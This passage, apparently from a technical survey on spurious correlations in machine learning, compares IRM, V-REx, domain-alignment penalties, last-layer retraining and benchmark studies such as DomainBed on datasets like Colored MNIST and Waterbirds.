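V-REx does better than IRM when the mix of inputs also changes between environments. The REx paper varied the balance of classes, digits or shades of colour between the environments of Colored MNIST. Under strong imbalance, none of 340 hyperparameter settings brought IRM above chance. V-REx exceeded chance in 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades, so it also failed with most settings.

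### Matching feature distributions

Domain-alignment methods instead try to give the features similar distributions in every environment. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second classifier to predict an image's environment from its features, and trains the feature layers to make that classifier fail. CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between the environments' feature covariances. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) applies a large family of functions to the features and penalises differences between the environments' average values of these functions.

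None of these penalties depends on the label, so all of them can miss a shortcut whose overall frequency stays constant. Suppose each environment of Colored MNIST has 1,000 images, 500 per label, and red correlates with label A in training.

| Images | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, label A | 400 | 450 | 50 |
| Red, label B | 100 | 50 | 450 |
| All red | 500 | 500 | 500 |

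A feature with the value +1 for red and −1 for green has the same distribution in every environment, including the test environment, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. DANN's environment classifier therefore does no better than chance on it, and the CORAL and MMD penalties are zero. Yet a classifier that uses this feature is wrong 90% of the time at test.

Matching features separately within each label would detect the change, since red accounts for 80% of label A in the first environment and 90% in the second. Arjovsky and colleagues say that this could in principle work as well as IRM on Colored MNIST. The matching would fail if the mix of digits also changed, because even the shape features within a label would then differ between environments.

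Matching can also damage a good classifier. If half the examples in one environment are positive and 90% in another, forcing the predictions to have the same distribution in both means predicting positive for only half of the second. Accuracy there cannot exceed 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 20%, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.)

A penalty can avoid both problems if it compares losses within each label. For each label, Yi and colleagues penalise the largest difference in average loss between examples with different values of the shortcut feature. This difference is 1.73 for the colour-only classifier and 0 for the shape-only one. They prove that, when only the correlation shifts, the gap between training loss and expected test loss is at most this difference, averaged over the labels, plus the ordinary generalisation error. Computing the penalty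 directly requires labels for the shortcut feature, but they also give an estimate that does not.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, argue that invariant representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. A representation can contain both colour and shape while the final layer uses only shape, so invariance is not necessary. It is not sufficient because the features of one class in training can coincide with those of the opposite class at test, as they do for colour in the table above. Galstyan and colleagues also prove that a classifier makes no test errors if it makes none in training and its features are invariant within each class across all training and test domains. But training can enforce this invariance only on the training domains.

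In their experiments on Colored MNIST, most algorithms achieved invariance across the training domains but not at test. A representation that combines colour and shape could explain this. Colour and shape indicate the same label in 65% of images in the first training environment and 70% in the second, but in only 30% at test, so their joint distribution is nearly constant during training and then changes. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, invariance increased across all the hospitals, including unseen ones, but the features became less useful for classifying slides from the unseen hospitals.

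### IRM on text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They used Amazon book reviews labelled as helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and descriptions of thrillers and romances. In each dataset they created shortcuts in three ways:

- In the label-generated case, they inserted a neutral word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common function words.
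- In the confounding case, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted feature.
- In the selection case, they kept mostly texts in which an existing property, such as length, matched the label.

The shortcut predicted the label more reliably in one training environment than in the other, for example 90% versus 70% of the time, and its link to the label was reversed in the test data. ERM and IRM both trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, DistilBERT.

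| Shortcut | Dataset | ERM, reversed shortcut | IRM, reversed shortcut | IRM's change on data like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Books | 11.7% | 67.2% | −5.6 points |
| Label-generated | News | 41.7% | 79.8% | −4.1 points |
| Label-generated | Films | 14.7% | 72.8% | −2.2 points |
| Confounding | Books | 50.1% | 63.8% | −3.6 points |
| Confounding | News | 24.4% | 69.9% | −11.7 points |
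| Confounding | Films | 62.2% | 69.1% | −2.2 points |
| Selection | Books | 54.4% | 72.1% | −5.5 points |
| Selection | News | 75.6% | 83.6% | −4.5 points |
| Selection | Films | 20.9% | 70.1% | −7.8 points |

IRM's accuracy was 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than ERM's when the shortcut reversed, and 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data. The gains under reversal varied mainly because ERM's accuracy did, while IRM's stayed between 64% and 84%.

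These results need some caution because Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty strength by accuracy on the reversed data, although most of the strengths they tried gave similar scores. In that search, ERM also beats IRM in every confounding setting, which conflicts with the main table.

The same search shows how much IRM's advantage depends on label noise. For the label-generated shortcut in book reviews, ERM's accuracy fell from 41.2% with clean labels to 6.1% with 25% noise, while IRM stayed at about 67%. In news articles with clean labels, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3% at the penalty strength used in the main experiments.

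Two further tests used more natural shortcuts. In short biographies where gender correlated with profession, IRM raised average accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8% when the correlation was reversed. The other test inserted actors' names into 5% of film reviews, with one actor linked to positive reviews and another to negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The language model may have learned associations with the names during pretraining, which could make them harder to ignore without losing useful information.

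In all these tests, Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments so that the shortcut's reliability varied. They cite earlier work on MultiNLI in which IRM helped little when the environments were the text's natural genres, and more when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

### Conditions for IRM to work

IRM cannot detect a shortcut that is equally reliable in every training environment. In the text study, IRM's accuracy when the shortcut's correlation was reversed generally rose as the shortcut's reliability differed more between training environments. When the reliability did not differ, IRM had no more information than ERM.

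Handling several shortcuts may also require several environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear regression with d input dimensions and a representation of rank r. It requires more than d − r + d/r environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways, so at least eight when d = 10 and r = 5. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear networks, although two environments were enough on Colored MNIST.

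The stable feature must also support the same prediction in every environment, which may not hold if class proportions change. Suppose the label determines the distribution of the text, as a film's genre shapes its description. If one class makes up 50% of the data in one environment and 90% in another, the correct log-odds for that class are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 higher in the second environment for every text. No single classifier is optimal in both, even though each genre's descriptions are unchanged. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced.

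Finally, a large network can satisfy either penalty by memorising training examples. If its loss is practically zero on every training example, the IRMv1 derivatives and the variance in V-REx are practically zero too. A network that classifies most waterbirds by the background and memorises the exceptions can therefore satisfy both penalties. As with group DRO, these methods can help only if something prevents the network from reaching that solution.

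### Robustness to label noise

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, suggest that IRM and V-REx themselves make memorisation harder, and that this explains part of their success. Their analysis starts from the number of examples an ERM classifier must memorise. Suppose a shortcut agrees with the true label in a share γ of n examples, and noise then flips a share η of the labels. A classifier based on the stable feature must memorise ηn flipped examples. One based on the shortcut must memorise more, and the difference is

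$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

With 1,000 examples, a 95% correlation and no label noise, a model that uses the shortcut must memorise 50 examples, while one that uses the stable feature need not memorise any. With 25% label noise, the first must memorise 275 examples and the second 250. This halves the stable feature's advantage to 25 examples, so a shortcut that needs smaller weights can more easily give the solution with smaller weights overall, even after memorisation. Qiao and Low prove a version of this for linear classifiers with more dimensions than examples.

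IRM counteracts memorisation by changing the gradient. For a single example with margin m, Qiao and Low's formula is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary gradient by

$$1-2\lambda m\,\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)\bigl(1-m\,\sigma(m)\bigr)$$

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). With λ = 100, this factor is negative for margins between about 0.01 and 1.26. At a margin of 0.5 it is about −25, so the update strongly reduces the network's confidence instead of increasing it. The formula treats each example separately, however, whereas the actual penalty uses the average over an environment, in which the derivatives of different examples can cancel.

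In experiments on Colored MNIST, ERM was competitive when there was little label noise, but IRM and V-REx did much better than ERM as the noise increased. After prolonged training with 25% label noise, ERM and group DRO had memorised many of the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx had memorised far fewer.

The advantage did not carry over to real images. Qiao and Low divided Waterbirds and CelebA into two environments with different shares of the rare groups and added 10% label noise. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 64.6% for ERM, 63.3% for IRM and 66.6% for V-REx. On CelebA, the figures were 65.4%, 62.4% and 69.9%. No method was consistently best across all their datasets and noise levels.

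They offer several possible reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time for memorisation, and gender may be harder to learn than hair colour. The environments may also have been too similar, since the strength of the correlation differed by less than 2 percentage points between them, compared with 10 in Colored MNIST. For a classifier that uses only the shortcut at a fixed confidence, the V-REx penalty grows with the square of this difference, so a 2-point difference produces a twenty-fifth of the penalty of a 10-point difference.

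## What retraining the last layer reveals

A method can raise worst-group accuracy by making the network learn a stable feature that ordinary training would miss, or by changing how much weight the final layer gives to features the network learns anyway. To tell these apart, researchers freeze the representation and retrain the final linear layer from scratch on data in which every group is equally common.

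Suppose a network represents each bird image by two numbers, b for the bird and g for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. A final layer that computes b + 2g misclassifies every waterbird on land, because 1 − 2 is negative. A new final layer trained on group-balanced data, where the background does not predict the label, gives g no weight and classifies all four groups correctly. If the representation contained only g, waterbirds and landbirds on land would have the same representation, so with any final layer their accuracies would add up to 100% and the lower one could not exceed 50%.

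The same idea splits a method's gain over ERM into two parts. Let O be worst-group accuracy with the original final layer and R the accuracy with the refitted one. Then

$$O_{\text{method}}-O_{\text{ERM}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{method}}-R_{\text{ERM}})}_{\text{features}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{ERM}}-O_{\text{ERM}})-(R_{\text{method}}-O_{\text{method}})}_{\text{weighting}}$$

### The procedure

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson call the procedure deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They fine-tune a pretrained network on the ordinary training data with ERM. They then take every example of the smallest group in the validation data and an equal number from each other group, and fit a logistic regression to the frozen features of these examples. An L1 penalty on the weights lets the new layer drop irrelevant features, and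 the strength of this penalty is the only setting they tune. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Retrained, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Retrained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
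| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On every dataset, retraining the last layer came within 3 points of group DRO, which needs group labels for all the training data. But some of the gain on CelebA may again come from predicting blond hair more often, because balancing the groups also balances the classes.

An experiment on Waterbirds avoids this problem because it leaves the final layer unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of an ordinary ERM network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even for a network trained only on images whose backgrounds matched the bird type, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds had more influence on their predictions.

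ERM does not always learn the stable feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images that join a simple digit to a harder picture. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network with a refitted last layer could classify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always agreed with the label, refitting still worked if the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

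### How much the balanced data matter

Whether retraining the last layer helps depends on how balanced the groups are in the data used for it. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated earlier reports that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as imbalanced as the training data. They kept the amount of data constant and varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for training and retraining. Retraining improved significantly on ERM only when its data had better-balanced groups than the training data, and it did harm when the balance was worse.

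They had initially hypothesised instead that ERM squeezes each class's training features towards a single point dominated by the majority group, while held-out features stay spread out and allow a better maximum-margin classifier. They found no strong evidence of this collapse within the usual training time, and the refitted layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

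Another of their results supports the claim that ERM learns the stable feature. A last layer refitted on data with a given group ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio, and the match was closest on CivilComments. If imbalanced training had badly damaged the features, the refitted layer should have done worse.

### Comparing training methods

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used retraining to compare the representations that different methods produce. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO before retraining, and 91.1% and 90.0% respectively after it. By the formula above, group DRO's gain of 21.8 points consists of −1.1 points from features and 22.9 from weighting.

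The pattern held on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. Methods that give rare groups or classes more weight also did better than ERM before retraining, but afterwards no method led ERM by more than 1 or 2 points. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on the satellite images, where the retraining data came from the same later period as the test images.

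Training settings that strongly affect ERM's scores often affect only how the last layer weights features. On CelebA, a network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards. Early stopping raised the original scores of several methods but made little difference to their scores after retraining. These results help explain why published ERM baselines differ so much on the same dataset.

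The choice of network and pretraining had a much larger effect on the features. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays. Except on the X-rays, models with higher average accuracy on the training distribution also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

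Pretraining also limits what Waterbirds can show about a training method. Retraining only the final layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet gave 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. Since most of the useful features were present before training on Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues advise against using it as the main measure of feature learning. On the other datasets, training improved the features of every model they tried.

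Retraining the last layer achieves less when the network has not been pretrained. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on their own version of Waterbirds and measured accuracy on the two minority groups together. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 67.4% to 73.3%, and group DRO reached only 76.7%, so better weighting could not make up for weak features.

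### Where a new final layer is not enough

Even a pretrained network may not have learned enough of the stable feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on pictures whose shape and texture indicate different objects. It classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images stripped of their original texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

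In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) got a mixed result when they tested last-layer retraining on classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half the benign images show coloured patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, malignant lesions with patches, the researchers pasted patches onto malignant validation and test images.

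| Group | ERM | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that retraining the last layer raises worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. After retraining, accuracy is lowest on benign lesions without patches, so worst-group accuracy rises only to 77.7%.

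Patches also do not explain ERM's errors on malignant lesions, since its accuracy on them was about the same with and without a patch. The training data contained over seven times as many benign images as malignant ones, so much of the gain from retraining may come from balancing the classes. After retraining, pasted patches raised accuracy on malignant lesions by 13 points, so the new layer may have learned to associate pasted patches with malignancy.

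Le and colleagues also examined individual units with heat maps. Some units that kept a large weight after retraining responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. A linear layer can sometimes separate features that units mix. For example, if one unit computes b + g and another b − g, adding them cancels the background, g. But a linear layer cannot as easily separate features when a unit switches between them, because the unit's output is not a fixed sum of the two.

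Chew and Wang measured how much this mixing affects the prediction. Their images combined a digit (the shortcut) with a photograph (the stable feature). They replaced each half in turn with the same half of another image, and calculated the photograph's share of the total change in output. This share was 69.9% for ERM, 81.6% after retraining the last layer, and 95.6% for a network trained without the spurious correlation.

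Chew and Wang attribute the remaining reliance on the digit to the pooling layer. Before pooling, the photograph and the digit activate the same channels at different positions, and averaging over positions mixes them. They replaced the pooling layer with a small attention module that learns which positions to use, and fitted the module and the final layer on 1,000 balanced images. The photograph's share rose to 95.2%, and accuracy on the minority groups rose to 79.0%, from 75.6% with ordinary retraining. On Colored MNIST, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the module gave no clear benefit.

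A network can also lose useful information before its last layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) fitted linear classifiers to the outputs of earlier layers. With data from the shifted distribution, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last representation by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and 6.3 on a version of CelebA with several shortcuts. Non-linear classifiers gave similar results. The difference was only 0.1 points on Waterbirds, and a vision transformer gained 1.1 points on Colored MNIST.

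Earlier layers helped even when the new classifier was fitted to the original, imbalanced training data. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 56.0% with the last representation to 82.0% with the best earlier layer, although Uselis and Oh needed validation data from the shifted distribution to choose that layer. They suggest that the last representation is too specialised to the training set, possibly because the network memorises minority examples. As evidence, they found that new images from minority groups lay further from their own group's training images in the last representation than in earlier ones.

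A low score after retraining does not prove that the network failed to learn the stable feature. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly argues that if masking inputs after training fails to restore performance, a different final layer might still recover the information.

### Applying the test to the other techniques

If an auxiliary task teaches the network features that ERM misses, it should raise the score after the last layer is retrained as well as before. Several groups have tested this for self-supervised pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues started a ResNet-50 from three kinds of self-supervised ImageNet pretraining, trained it with ERM and refitted the last layer. The results were close to those from supervised pretraining but no better overall. Shi and colleagues found a large advantage for self-supervised features when the correlation was perfect, while Hamidieh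 and colleagues found that balanced retraining did not make up for weak features learned from scratch. Kulkarni and colleagues trained the classifier jointly with the auxiliary task and took their worst-group scores from that classifier, so the scores combine the effects on the features and on the last layer.

Spectral decoupling, which penalises logits, could improve the features by counteracting gradient starvation, or it could only stop the final layer from relying too heavily on the shortcut. Its score after retraining should be higher than that of ERM in the first case and the same in the second. Chew and Wang compared the two methods on Spuco-Animals, a four-class dataset in which backgrounds correlate with animal type. Retraining worked better on a network trained with spectral decoupling than on an ERM network, both with an ordinary final layer and with their attention module. This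 is evidence that the penalty improved the features, but it comes from one dataset and one type of network.

It may not apply to Colored MNIST, where the colour-removal probe in *Gradient Starvation* showed that the penalised network used shape as well as colour. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary ERM networks also represent shape on a version of that dataset, even when they misclassify every image in the worst group. Determining whether the penalty improved the features there would require refitting the last layer of both networks.

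If feature-dropping raised the score after last-layer retraining, that would mean muting features had forced the network to learn something new, whereas an unchanged score would mean muting had only spread the weight over existing features. Huang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues report RSC results for the original classifier, so their results do not distinguish these cases.

Izmailov and colleagues tested Random Erasing, which blanks out a random block of each training image, and it lowered the retrained score on Waterbirds. They suggest that a block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background, which encourages the network to learn the background. As evidence, they report that a new layer could identify the background slightly better after Random Erasing, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.8% against 91.4% without augmentation, but that difference is smaller than the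 variation between runs. RSC selects features by how predictive they are instead of at random, so it could affect the representation differently from Random Erasing.

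## How much of the gains survives a common test

Published gains over ERM depend on how well each paper tuned its ERM baseline. On CelebA, tuning alone changed the baseline's score by more than 20 points. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ERM with thirteen specialised methods, using the same networks, image augmentation and hyperparameter search for all of them.

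### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets, including PACS and Colored MNIST. For each method and held-out test domain, they trained 20 models with randomly drawn hyperparameters and kept one. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, so their error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search. In total, they trained 58,000 models.

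ERM averaged 81.9% on four common benchmarks, while the best published results on each, from whichever method held the record, averaged 81.6%. On PACS the published record was still higher than ERM, at 87.8% against 85.5%, but RSC, the method that set it, scored only 85.2% when it was rerun for the comparison.

The table shows average accuracy over all seven datasets. The three rows differ in the data used to choose among the 20 models.

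| Validation data | ERM | CORAL | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains as training | 66.6% | 67.5% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 63.2% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 60.6% |
| Test domain | 68.7% | 69.2% | 66.9% | 68.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules, but CORAL leads by 1.8 points in the second row of their own figures. They also report that no improvement was statistically significant, but with three repetitions a real gain of a point or two can easily fail to reach significance. The study does rule out gains as large as many papers had reported, at least in this setting.

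ERM did well partly because of the larger network. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 raised its average accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any specialised method added. Many of the other methods become ERM when their penalty is set to zero, so a fair hyperparameter search will bring them close to ERM wherever the penalty does not help.

These averages contain little information about correlation shift. Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets built around it, and DomainBed averages its score over three test environments, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When the 90% environment is the test set, the training data come from the other two, and colour agrees with the label in only 45% of the pooled images. Colour is then a weak predictor of the label in training, and ERM scores 71.7%, close to the 75% that shape allows. Only the 10% environment,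 where the correlation is reversed, tests whether a network relies on colour.

### How model selection can create a gain

In the reversed environment, the choice of validation data matters more than the choice of method.

| Validation data | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same environments as training | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Each training environment, held out in turn | 10.0% | 23.1 ± 10.7% | 10.1% |
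| Test environment | 28.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% |

Suppose the search produces one model that uses colour and another that uses shape. On validation data with the training correlations, the colour model scores 85% and the shape model 75%, so the rule selects the colour model, which then scores 10% at test. All fourteen methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5% at test under this rule. If IRM had produced a model that ignored colour, the rule would have rejected it. On validation data from the test environment, the colour model scores 10% and the shape model 75%, so the shape model is selected instead.

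IRM's large gain needs both its penalty and validation data that resemble the test data. Such data alone raised ERM's accuracy by 18.7 points, the penalty alone raised it by 0.2, and the two together raised it by 48.5. Training with the penalty produces some models that rely less on colour, and the validation data make it possible to identify them. But anyone who has such data already knows that the link between colour and label will break.

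Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call model selection on the test domain an oracle and reject it as a valid way to benchmark. When they use it, they limit its power by checking each set of hyperparameters only once, at the end of training. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a specified way to choose its hyperparameters.

Holding out each training environment in turn fails on Colored MNIST for two reasons. First, there are only two training environments, so each trial network is trained on just one. The variance in V-REx is then zero, and IRM has no second environment to compare with the first. Second, colour remains the better predictor in whichever environment is held out.

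Under diversity shift, access to the test domain helps much less. It raised ERM's seven-dataset average by 2.1 points, and part of that came from Colored MNIST. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured an advantage of 0.07 to 1.26 points on DomainNet and NICO++, two large datasets with changes of style or setting. They recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains, because one set of hyperparameters cannot suit all of them equally well. Using three test domains instead of one reduced the advantage by 35% to 79%.

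### Rankings under the two kinds of shift

Ye and colleagues extended this approach to sixteen algorithms, including ERM, and separated the datasets by type of shift. Four datasets, including PACS, have mainly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO have mainly correlation shift. They used a two-layer network for Colored MNIST and a ResNet-18 for the rest, and again ran three searches of 20 trials for each algorithm and dataset.

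An algorithm scores +1 on a dataset if its mean accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is inside. Its ranking score is the sum of these scores over the datasets with one type of shift. The table gives average accuracy on the three datasets with correlation shift. It includes SagNet, which randomises an image's style while keeping its content.

| Method | Score, diversity shift | Score, correlation shift | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
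|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| V-REx | −1 | +1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |

No algorithm beat ERM under both diversity shift and correlation shift. Only RSC, MMD and SagNet beat it under diversity shift, and only V-REx and group DRO beat it under correlation shift. All five scored below ERM under the other shift. On ImageNet-V2, CORAL and SagNet did worse than ERM, as RSC had.

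The reversal is less firm than the scores suggest, because the scoring rule ignores the size of each difference and the error bar of the algorithm being compared with ERM. On PACS, ERM's error bar rounds to zero, so SagNet got a full point for an accuracy of 81.6 ± 0.4% against ERM's 81.5%. The positive scores for V-REx and group DRO come entirely from Colored MNIST, where V-REx beat ERM by 26.4 percentage points and group DRO by 2.6. On CelebA and NICO, both were within ERM's error bar.

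Random guessing scores 50% on Colored MNIST, so MMD's 50.7% could come from a network that has learned nothing useful about the digits. IRM's 60.2% is 30 points above ERM, but 20 of those points only bring accuracy up to the level of guessing. The remaining 10 must come from shape, which could supply as many as 25 points above guessing.

On CelebA, by contrast, the largest gain over ERM was 0.3 points, and IRM lost 1.8, even though Ye and colleagues selected models using data from the test distribution. One reason may be that the training environments were more alike than those of Colored MNIST. Gender agrees with hair colour 96.2% and 92.4% of the time in the two environments of this version of CelebA, and the setting agrees with the class 97.6% and 95.1% of the time in NICO. The V-REx penalty on a shortcut grows with the square of the difference between these rates. The difference is 10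 points on Colored MNIST, so the penalty is about a seventh as large on CelebA and a seventeenth as large on NICO. ERM also left less room for improvement on CelebA than on Colored MNIST, since it already classified 87.2% of the test faces correctly.

Ye and colleagues cite both spectral decoupling and a jigsaw task but tested neither, and the first release of DomainBed doesn't include them. Puli and colleagues came closest to a common test of spectral decoupling, because they tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every method in the same way. The gains reported for jigsaw puzzles were measured on unseen styles by the researchers who proposed the method.

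### Augmentation and pretraining

The third large comparison found bigger improvements, but mostly from techniques outside domain generalisation. Wiles and colleagues tested 19 methods on six datasets and trained more than 85,000 models. The methods included network architectures, image augmentation, pretraining and five domain-generalisation algorithms, among them IRM, CORAL and DANN. To create a spurious correlation, they added a small number of images in which two attributes varied independently to a large set in which the attributes always went together.

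Learned augmentation did best in this setting. It used CycleGAN, a generative model that translates images from one kind to another, to change the shortcut attribute without changing the rest of the image. If most hearts in the training set are red, for example, the model can generate blue ones to fill in the missing combinations. This requires labels for the shortcut attribute and a generator that does not alter the stable feature.

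Pretraining on ImageNet and standard augmentation, such as random crops and flips, also helped on average. The domain-generalisation algorithms added little and were rarely much better than simple augmentation. Wiles and colleagues chose models for the spurious-correlation tests using validation data from the training distribution, so these gains did not depend on knowing which correlation would fail to hold in the test data.

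No technique worked on every dataset. Pretraining gave no consistent benefit on tissue slides or wildlife photographs. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of simple coloured objects but harmful on the tissue slides, where colour can carry information about the cells. An augmentation helps when it varies something irrelevant to the label, and what is irrelevant depends on the task.

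DomainBed and the study by Wiles and colleagues mostly agree, although only the latter presents its results as evidence of progress beyond ERM. DomainBed trained every method with augmentation and used pretrained models on all datasets except those derived from MNIST, so its ERM baseline already included the techniques that Wiles and colleagues found most useful.

Pretraining makes it harder to tell what a method has learned from its training domains. Yu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and compared training only the last layer, so that all the features came from ImageNet, with training the whole network. The last column of the table gives the Fréchet inception distance between each PACS style and ImageNet, which measures how much the two collections of images differ.

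| Test style | Last layer only | Whole network | Distance from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% | 104 |
| Art paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% | 128 |
| Cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% | 149 |
| Sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% | 210 |

For photographs, learning new features from the other three styles brought no benefit. On Office-Home it lowered accuracy, from 67.9% when only the last layer was trained to 65.5% when the whole network was trained. A method could therefore rank higher by preserving ImageNet features better, without learning anything more general from its training domains.

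Yu and colleagues regard this as a leak of test information and recommend self-supervised pretraining or no pretraining. With features from MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, training the whole network on Office-Home beat training only a linear layer by 13.9 points. This does not prove that the leak was gone, since a linear layer may have more difficulty using those features.

The same difficulty affects tests of spurious correlations on Waterbirds, where, as Izmailov and colleagues found, pretraining already supplies most of the useful features.

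### Which benchmarks can detect a shortcut

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on unseen domains depends mainly on the network's original ImageNet accuracy. On a benchmark where this holds, a generally better network scores higher on both familiar and unfamiliar images, so a gain is useful but is not evidence that the network relies less on a shortcut.

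On Colored MNIST, by contrast, switching from colour to shape lowers accuracy on data like the training data and raises it at test. A benchmark can expose a shortcut without this conflict. On Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so a perfect classifier would do best both on data like the training data and at test. Networks with similar average accuracy still differ widely in worst-group accuracy, as the ERM runs of Sagawa and colleagues did. A benchmark cannot measure reliance on a shortcut unless equally accurate models differ in this way.

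A benchmark's name or stated difficulty is a poor guide to how much room it leaves for improvement over ERM. Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, comes in versions labelled easy, medium and hard. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on one easy version, which leaves little for other methods to correct. In the same series, ERM scored 34.5% on the medium version and 71.7% on the hard one.

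### Results from 2026

The three large comparisons date from 2021, and newer benchmarks include harder correlations and larger models. In the many-to-many versions of Spawrious, two dog breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share another pair, and the pairs are swapped at test. The background therefore always narrows the answer to the correct two breeds in training, but to the wrong two at test.

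In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) tested several older penalties on the hard many-to-many version with a ResNet-50 and 20 search trials per method. Their own method, eX2L, uses background labels to train a second network to recognise the background, and penalises the classifier for using the same parts of the image. The table combines their worst-group scores with those of Roder and Schweighofer, who also used a ResNet-50 for the trained methods.

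| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.9% | Medina and colleagues |
| IRM | 35.2% | Medina and colleagues |
| CORAL | 53.7% | Medina and colleagues |
| DANN | 55.4% | Medina and colleagues |
| eX2L | 66.3% | Medina and colleagues |
| ERM | 51.3% | Roder and Schweighofer |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | Roder and Schweighofer |
| Last-layer retraining | 39.1% | Roder and Schweighofer |
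| Background swapping | 64.3% | Roder and Schweighofer |
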